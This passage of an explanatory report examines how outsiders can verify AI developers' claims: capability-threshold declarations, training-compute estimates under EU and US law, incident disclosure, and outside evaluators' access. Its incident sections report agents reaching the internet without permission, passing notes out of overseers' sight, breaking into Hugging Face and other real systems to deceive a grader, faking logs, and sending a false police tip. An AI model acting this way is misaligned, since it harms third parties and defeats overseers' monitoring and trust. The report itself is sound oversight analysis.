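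| November 9, system card | Mythos 5.2 | Threshold not met, with uncertainty |
| November 10, prospectus | Future models and the overall pace of progress | Threshold met |

The models, the date and the definition all changed between February and August, so a reader cannot tell from the two reports alone how much riskier Anthropic's AI had become. The definition seems to have stayed the same between August and November, since Zinner found nothing newer on Anthropic's policy page than the August report. The date moved by almost four months, and Anthropic had built stronger models by then. But the company also switched from assessing what it had observed to assessing what it expected, which its policy allows.

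Relying on expectations makes sense for an early warning. Benchmark scores show that research has sped up only after the faster research has produced a model, so a developer that waits for them will act late. But readers can check a forecast even less than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw some of the forecasts. METR's separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), put progress at about twice its earlier pace, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

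It is therefore unclear how much of the change from "not yet" to "met" came from new facts. Other published figures don't settle it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speedup of at least 1.5, which is compatible with almost any account of what happened in the autumn. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read METR's assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already met the threshold. If METR was right that the July models might have met it too, Anthropic may have reached the threshold months before the prospectus and only later changed its mind about the evidence.

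The distinction between a model and a company also affects what Anthropic should do next. Its policy lists safeguards it plans to complete by the time models reach the threshold, including ambitious security research and an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to look for threats. FutureSearch notes that Anthropic's roadmap sets a target of January 1, 2027 for the monitoring, seven weeks after the company declared the threshold met. Anthropic is therefore late by its own plan if the declaration counts, but still has time if only a determination about a specific model does. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications". When the next risk report comes out, around February 2027, readers will be able to check whether Anthropic lists the safeguards as complete, but not whether they work.

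## Can outsiders check how much computing power a model took to train?

Training compute is a number, unlike a "low" risk rating, which is partly a matter of opinion, and lawmakers use it to decide which models need closer oversight. One advantage, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), is that it is "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate", and providers are mostly the developers themselves. Outsiders have to rely on what developers publish, which is very little for the most capable models.

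### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as having "systemic risk" unless the provider persuades the Commission that the model is an exception. This classification brings extra duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP.

| Law | Threshold | Who has the heaviest duties | Status in December 2026 |
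|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Providers of models with systemic risk | Duties apply since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Developers above the threshold with yearly revenue over $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | The same group | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

New York's law originally applied only to models that had also cost more than $100 million in compute. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment replaced that test with California's approach.

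These thresholds may change. California's definitions are due for annual updates (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025). The Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law, and *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of it among the year's priorities. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments wanted one and tens of models were about to pass 10^25.

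Under all three laws, the developer does the calculation. In the EU, it should estimate the total before the main training run begins. If it expects to cross the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and describing its method. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can then ask for more information. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute but sends no notification, so the Commission mainly hears from developers that put themselves above the threshold. California does not require developers to send the state a compute figure. Its attorney general would presumably have to ask for the calculation during an investigation.

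### Two estimates for DeepSeek-V3

The Commission's guidelines describe two ways to estimate training compute. The architecture-based approach needs the number of parameters P (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of tokens D (the word fragments it trains on):

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token, with about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how the parameters should change.

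The hardware-based approach needs the number of chips N, the time L for which they ran, their peak speed H and their utilisation U, which is the share of that peak they actually achieved:

C = N × L × H × U

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published enough about its V3 model for anyone to try both. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The architecture-based estimate is therefore

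6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The calculation should use the 37 billion parameters that V3 uses on each token, because the Commission offers its formula for models that use every parameter on every token. Using all 671 billion would give 6.0 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly place V3 above the EU threshold.

DeepSeek also reported 2.664 million chip hours of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed, 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. The hardware-based estimate is

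(2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (989 × 10^12) × U ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 × U

The two estimates agree if utilisation was about 35%. The check is useful even if DeepSeek doesn't report utilisation, because a very high or very low value would be suspicious. The same calculation gives about 30% for Apertus-70B, a Swiss open model, and the Commission assumes 50% in its examples. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) made a similar check with its own formulas. It predicted 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported for all stages of training.

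This check tests whether DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other, not whether they are true. Anyone can count the parameters because DeepSeek released the model, but the token count and chip hours are self-reported. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens and chip hours as it reported, the calculated utilisation would still be 35%. The check could also miss a single false figure. If any utilisation from 25% to 50% is believable, DeepSeek could have reported anything from 1.8 to 3.7 million chip hours without raising suspicion.

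*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubted the figures. It compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million chip hours, 11 times as many, for similar or worse performance. The formula predicts roughly that gap, because Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token, also 11 times as many as V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. The surprise was how well V3 performed for its compute, and outsiders could test its performance by running it.

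The widely quoted cost of V3, $5.576 million, is much less informative than the chip hours. DeepSeek multiplied its 2.788 million chip hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The result covers only the final training run, and the report excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the price of buying a cluster of 2,048 chips. The figure is a reasonable estimate of what repeating the run on rented chips would cost, but many people read it as the cost of developing the model.

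### When the developer doesn't publish the inputs

OpenAI published the parameter and token counts of GPT-3 in 2020. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Leading developers of closed models now generally do the same.

Developers disclose training details unevenly, even for models that anyone can download. A table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100 hours but no token count for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and 2,016 chips but neither tokens nor hours for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5. The gpt-oss hours imply about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 35% utilisation, but there is no second estimate to check this against. Neither formula can produce an estimate for ERNIE.

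Outsiders can sometimes estimate missing figures from news about data centres, remarks by executives, or the speed and price of the finished model, but the uncertainties compound quickly. Suppose an outsider knows that a company trained a model on 30,000 H100s, but only that the run took two to four months and that utilisation was between 25% and 45%. The total could then be anywhere from 3.8 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. That whole range is above the EU threshold, but nobody outside the company could tell whether the model also exceeds California's.

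Epoch AI keeps a public database of such estimates and grades them by confidence. It expects the best to be right to within a factor of 3, the middle group to within 10 and the speculative ones to within 30. Its estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^25. If that is right only to within a factor of 3, the true figure could be on either side of the EU threshold. Estimates this rough can show how compute has grown over a decade, because the growth is many times larger than the errors, but they are rarely precise enough to settle whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

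People who write about these laws disagree about which models they cover. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says the 10^26 threshold is several orders of magnitude above current models and that none meets it. But a statement quoted in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill refers to companies that have trained such models and already spend hundreds of millions of dollars on them. Brookings must be wrong about the distance. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, and its published chip hours imply about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 35% utilisation, which is within a factor of 3 of the threshold. It is harder to tell whether any company had crossed the threshold, because the most likely candidates had not published their figures.

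### What counts as training

Two honest people can also reach different totals because they count different things. The EU total is supposed to cover all the compute that contributed to a model's abilities, and the Commission's guidelines give examples of what to include and what to leave out:

| Include | Leave out |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and all later training of the model | Evaluations and safety testing |
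| Generating private synthetic data, including the part the developer threw away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merged into this one | Training a "parent" model from which this one learned |
| | Training reward models, which grade answers during training |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and gets rewarded for good ones, used to take a negligible share of training compute. DeepSeek reported 5,000 chip hours for all of V3's training after pre-training and extending its context length, less than 0.2% of the total. MiniMax reported about 258,000 chip hours for reinforcement learning alone on its M1 model, or three weeks on 512 chips. An outsider who knows only a model's size and its number of pre-training tokens will miss this compute. Writing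 the answers also takes compute, which the 6 × P × D formula doesn't include.

Synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote, can matter even more. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the EU threshold. But if a model with 400 billion parameters wrote those tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, generating them took another 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer kept only a tenth of what that model wrote, generating the text took 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the small model well over the threshold. Nobody could work this out by examining the small model. If the developer makes the data public, the compute used to generate it no longer counts, and the same model's total drops back to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

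Using a large model to teach a small one is called distillation. The EU leaves out the compute used to train the large model, so a developer can train a large model it never releases and sell one that took much less compute but inherits many of its abilities. New York's original law tried to address this by also covering models distilled from frontier models if their own compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. The definition New York later borrowed from California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). That list does not include synthetic data, so the same model may have a smaller total in California than in Europe.

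The guidelines also make a company responsible for its modified version of someone else's model if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer that keeps its figure secret can therefore make the rules stricter for companies that modify its model. For example, if the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, publishing that figure would raise the limit to 2 × 10^25, six times as high.

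The Commission accepts any method of estimation if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. This margin is sensible for a figure that the developer has to produce before training starts, but it makes the notification threshold less precise. A developer whose honest estimate is 8.0 × 10^24 has no duty to notify, even though the true total could be 1.04 × 10^25. The guidelines also aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

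### Possible outside checks

A regulator can ask the provider how much computing power it used. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. If a provider should have notified the Commission about a model and didn't, the Commission can classify the model itself and fine the provider.

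The AI Office has used its power to request information, though apparently not yet about compute. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

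Even if the AI Office asks to see the calculations, they will come from the developer. Checking raw training logs would take a lot of skilled labour, and the evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office's new whistleblower tool may be just as useful. The engineers who ran the chips know roughly how many were used and for how long, so they could report a company that invents a figure.

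Cloud companies hold better evidence because their own records show how many chips a customer used and for how many hours. The check on DeepSeek-V3 had to rely on DeepSeek's word for both numbers. Cloud records may include chip time spent on failed experiments or serving users, which doesn't count as training. They also don't help when a developer owns its chips, as DeepSeek apparently did, or when the cloud company and the developer are the same firm, like Google. The records already exist, but they are private business information, and outsiders have no general right to see them.

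President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to tell the US government about training runs above 10^26 operations, and it included a plan for cloud companies to report large runs by foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Outsiders can more easily find out about a developer's chip purchases and electricity use, but these only give an upper limit on the computing power used to train a model. That limit can be enough to rule out a large training run by a small developer. A laboratory with 500 H100s and no access to other chips could not reach 10^25 FLOP in a year at 35% utilisation. For a large company, the limit is too high to be useful. A 10^26 FLOP run would take about 80 million H100 hours, or 33,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the run draws 47 megawatts, less than 5% of the supply of a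 one-gigawatt data centre. An outsider could not tell from the electricity bill whether the company had done one such run, several or none.

Researchers have also proposed chips that keep a tamper-resistant record of their own use. An inspector could compare the record with the training runs a developer declared and look for hours of use that those runs don't explain. This would work for developers that own their chips, and it could separate training from other work better than an invoice can. But regulators can't rely on it today, because someone would first have to build the feature, get it into most of the world's AI chips and protect it from owners who have physical access to them.

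With the developer's cooperation, an auditor could check the figure without waiting for new hardware. They could count the model's parameters, compare the chip hours with invoices or power records, and search the training logs for tokens the developer left out. That is a lot of work for one number, which helps explain why Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to take the developer's figure on trust in less intensive audits.

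## How complete are developers' reports of AI incidents?

The completeness of the public record of AI incidents depends on what developers notice as well as what they are willing to admit. A developer knows how much computing power it used, even if it tells nobody, but it may not know that an incident happened. In July 2026, some AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing them. OpenAI took a week to find out.

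### What developers have to report

| Rules | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for the 24-hour deadline | A yearly summary without names, from 2027 |
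| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | A yearly report by that office |
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish |

Under the EU's code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

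California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, so a developer that takes three months to notice an incident has not missed the deadline. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill described a much stricter rule, with the 15 days running from the incident itself.

SB 53 also defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term covers four things:

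- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and this leads to death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, meaning one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, results in actual harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

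The attack on Hugging Face killed or injured no one and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the last of these could apply. The agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, but mostly to fool an automated grader, and it is debatable whether this made a catastrophe materially more likely. California may therefore not have required OpenAI to report the best-known AI incident of 2026.

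The public will see little of what developers do report. *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. Legislators and the governor may see them, but the copies they receive may leave out anything companies call a trade secret (CalMatters, 2025). The first yearly summary is due on January 1, 2027, and will contain only "anonymized and aggregated" information (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*), so readers may learn how many incidents the state reviewed but not which companies had them. So far, almost everything the public knows about AI incidents comes from victims or from developers that chose to publish.

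### Four filters

Four things have to happen before a developer makes an incident public. A person or a monitoring tool has to detect the event. Somebody then has to recognise it as an incident, rather than a glitch or normal behaviour in a test. That person has to report it to people who can act on it, and those people have to disclose it.

Nobody has measured how many events get through each filter, so the rates in this example are assumptions. Suppose a developer detects half of all events and recognises 70% of those as incidents. Staff pass 80% of the recognised incidents upward, and the leadership discloses 80% of what it hears about. The share of events that becomes public is

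0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.22

Only 22% of incidents become public, even though company leaders withhold just one in five of those they know about. At that rate, a company that has published 19 incidents has had about 85.

If a law made the leadership disclose everything, the share of events made public would rise to 28%. If the company instead detected 90% of events, with the other rates unchanged, the share would rise to 40%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but leadership can't disclose events the company doesn't detect. A company that starts publishing more incidents may therefore have improved its monitoring rather than lost control of its models.

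Serious events probably pass each filter more often than trivial ones, so using a single set of rates for all events is a simplification. The attack on Hugging Face was serious, but its early signs still did not pass every filter.

### What OpenAI knew before the attack

OpenAI's technical report of August 26 gives dates for the early signs. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for each other in an internal software service they were supposed to use only to install packages. By May 26, some had used the service to reach the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed around the same time. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the alert to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop.

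On July 4 the agents overloaded the service and it went down. Staff found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions and let the tests resume on July 7. The agents were back on the internet the next day, and they broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

OpenAI had therefore detected something at least three times before the attack. It said the significance of the agents' communication was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The early signs passed the first filter but stopped at the second or third. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

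Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the break-in on July 16, five days before OpenAI announced that it was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI system, though the company did not know whose. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its own systems, and while investigating it found some Hugging Face credentials. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that it already had, because the attacker had used them.

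OpenAI disclosed this quickly once it knew. Hugging Face might have worked out the answer anyway, since it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

### OpenAI's account and METR's

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's technical report, found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

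The table compares these reports with the first account, which OpenAI (2026) published on July 21.

| Point | OpenAI, July 21 | OpenAI, August 26 | METR, August 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | To get the test's solutions | To get the test's solutions | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked and trick it |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release model" | Mainly an internal research prototype, with some activity by Sol | About 95% the prototype and 5% Sol |
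| Detection | OpenAI's security team found the activity internally | An alert on July 19 about OpenAI's own systems, linked to Hugging Face on July 20 | Not examined |
| Early signs | None mentioned | Signs in May, June and early July | Mostly not examined |

The July claim about detection was true of activity on OpenAI's own network, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face by itself, which it had not. OpenAI also corrected the term "pre-release model" a week later, saying it had never intended to release the prototype.

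The difference over motive matters more. According to METR, the agents worked out within hours how to generate the correct answer to any task in the test, so they had little need to steal answers. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found each answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to get past that check. OpenAI's August report still described the models as trying to find or steal solutions. This is partly true, since Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, lists getting specific solutions among the agents' other reasons for the attack. But a developer that believes OpenAI's version might conclude that it only has to hide its answer keys better, whereas METR's version suggests that models will attack a third party to learn how to deceive whoever grades them.

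METR's investigation does not settle how well OpenAI handled the early signs. OpenAI defined the dates and questions, could redact non-public information, and excluded its own response process. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The best available evidence on the four filters, the account of who knew what in May and June, therefore still comes only from OpenAI. However, the account is unflattering to OpenAI, which would probably have left out the June 27 alert if it were inventing the account.

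The evidence METR did see also had weaknesses. More than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately faked. The fakes METR found were all small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out more convincing ones. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although Sol had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

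Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents, and that its report was less technical than the one Hugging Face had released in July. Without those instructions, outsiders can't judge how far the agents departed from what OpenAI had asked them to do.

### What turned up when developers searched

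The delay between an event and its disclosure varied a lot in 2026:

| Event | When it happened | When the developer found it | When others heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | July 23–24 | Victims from July 27, the public on July 30 |
| OpenAI agents first reach the internet through the package service | May 26 | Around the same time | August 5 |
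| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | June | By September | The Australian government in September |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | The break-in on July 16, OpenAI's role on July 21 |
| Claude sends a false tip to police | July 18 | After about two months | The public on October 9 |

Anthropic found its three cases only because it searched for them after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had believed the test environment had no internet connection, and had told the models so. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

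The search took about a day, but the oldest incident had happened about three months earlier. Anthropic had the evidence all along, and it acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. If these events had counted as critical safety incidents under SB 53, Anthropic would still have been well within the 15-day reporting period, because that period would have started on July 24.

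The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later, much larger search brought the total to four cases, all in tests built by the same partner. The first search had therefore either missed one of them or not covered it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them and alerts a person. If it works, it will improve detection of this type of incident.

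Searches like these find only what their designers think to look for. On July 18, during an automated test on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a Philadelphia police form to send an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The incident did not involve a model escaping. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), those instructions did not rule out filling in forms. The police had marked the tip as spam and did not investigate it. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The public learned of the tip 83 days after it was sent. *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) covers other cases from the same disclosure.

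The Medicare case is worse from the victim's point of view. Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June and that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The AI laws described above would not have helped much, because they require developers to report to state or EU authorities, not to victims.

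By October 16, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The public learned about many of them at least three months after they happened. In late July, OpenAI wrote that its review had so far found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. That may well still be true, but readers could not have guessed from that statement how many smaller cases OpenAI would later publish.

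### The developers' side

The developers deserve some credit for finding many of these cases themselves and publishing them without any clear legal duty to do so. Two of the three organisations that Claude had broken into had not noticed until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published. Without Anthropic's search, those intrusions might never have been discovered.

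Anthropic also disclosed evidence against its own interpretation of the incidents. It argued that they were closer to an operational failure than to a problem with Claude's values, because Claude believed it was in a simulation. But it reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had realised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and had carried on. Readers can't check this with the victims, because Anthropic did not name them.

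Developers that disclose incidents risk lawsuits and bad publicity. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November, and every published case produces headlines about rogue AI. METR stands by its report's conclusions but admits that it took such incentives into account when drafting it, because it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outside investigators.

These incentives make comparisons between companies misleading. OpenAI and Anthropic look worse than competitors that have published nothing, but those competitors may not have looked for incidents. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and that METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones. Until developers do this, a lack of reported incidents is very weak evidence that a company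 is safe.

### What Cruise left out

Driverless cars are a useful comparison because companies have to report crashes and are unlikely to miss serious ones. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report serious crashes involving automated vehicles, initially within one day.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

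Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. When the company met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the day after the crash, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate. Cruise staff tried to play the full video, but connection problems may have kept officials from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV learned of it from another government agency and got the full video about ten days later.

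The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $500,000 under a deal with federal prosecutors in which it admitted filing a false report. These sums were small next to the billions Cruise had cost General Motors, and losing the permits hurt the business much more. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide, its chief executive resigned within a month, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024.

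Cruise's crash passed the first three filters within hours and failed at the fourth. At OpenAI, by contrast, the early signs never reached leaders who understood them. Penalties for false reports work well against the first kind of failure but much less well against the second. They could even make the second worse by discouraging developers from searching their records, since a developer that doesn't search has nothing to report.

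Regulators also had a better chance of catching Cruise because the crash happened on a public street, with an injured person, emergency crews and a camera. When an agent misbehaves inside a developer's own test systems, the developer may be the only witness.

### Who else detects incidents

Victims are the most obvious alternative source. Hugging Face, a technically strong victim, caught the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events. But it could not tell at first which model was responsible, and guessed that it was either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one. Most victims have less expertise, and some, like the Philadelphia police, have no reason to suspect that an AI was involved.

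Outside detection still adds something. If victims and others exposed 10% of events, independently of the developer, the share that becomes public in the earlier example would rise from 22% to

1 − (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.30

The 10% is another assumption, and the gain would be smaller if outsiders mostly noticed the same large events that developers do.

Journalists can find omissions, as Forlini did, but in 2026 much of their reporting on these incidents started from the developers' own posts. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely largely on news reports and reader submissions. They are good for finding patterns among known cases, but they have the same gaps as the news coverage.

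Whistleblowers are better placed to reveal incidents that staff recognised but the company never disclosed. SB 53 protects some of them, mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that outside evaluators get no protection from retaliation, and that the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only harms above a high threshold. An OpenAI employee who wanted to report the June 27 alert to the authorities would have struggled to argue that a few agents leaving each other notes posed a danger on that scale.

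## What do outside evaluators see, and what may they publish?

A few outside evaluators test a developer's models or review its evidence. Developers show them evidence that victims, journalists and most regulators never get, and in exchange the evaluators usually accept limits on what they may publish. Those limits partly determine how much their verdict adds to the developer's own.

### The main evaluators

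| Evaluator | Type and money | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR | US nonprofit that runs on donations | What AI agents can do alone, and whether developers could lose control of them |
| Apollo Research | British research organisation that began on philanthropic grants | Deception by AI models |
| SecureBio | US nonprofit with philanthropic grants | Biological weapons and pandemics |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body, public money | Cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control |
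| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government body, public money | Risks to national security |

Outside evaluators' access varies from case to case. The US center had a second version of GPT-5.5 that refused fewer requests, so it could measure what the model could do if somebody got around the safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture among the company's evaluators. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face.

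A developer can also refuse to submit a model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute. Three months later, the Foreign Office told an MP in a written answer that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Both can be true, because the Foreign Office did not claim that the institute tests all of them, but readers could not tell from the answer that Anthropic had recently declined.

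METR's finances are unusually well documented. It lists foundations such as Pew and Packard among its donors, along with individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK AI Security Institute. It earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does use a significant amount of free computing on the companies' models.

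Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on companies for access to unreleased models and internal data. If a company withdraws that access, METR has much less to report. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that needs the company's permission to do its main work can't fully meet that standard, whoever funds it. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) found many open questions about the field's independence and its science.

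### METR's terms through 2026

METR states near the top of its reports what the company was allowed to remove, so readers can see how METR's terms with companies have changed. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had to submit evaluation reports to the company for approval. METR's Lucas Sato said the public version of its 2025 GPT-5 evaluation left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that none of this affected METR's conclusions.

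In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR received five passages Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). These materials are useful, but they contain only what Anthropic chose to write down.

For the next project, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including its raw reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, agreed with each on what it could disclose, and in May published a joint report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The joint report concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without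 human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response. But the terms left them considerable influence:

- A company could leave at any time before approving the use of its information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. Readers know that four companies finished, but not whether a fifth started.
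- Companies could redact or anonymise any private information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that some interesting details supporting its main claims disappeared without a note.
- METR wanted to keep good relations with the companies. It therefore objected to few redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between them.

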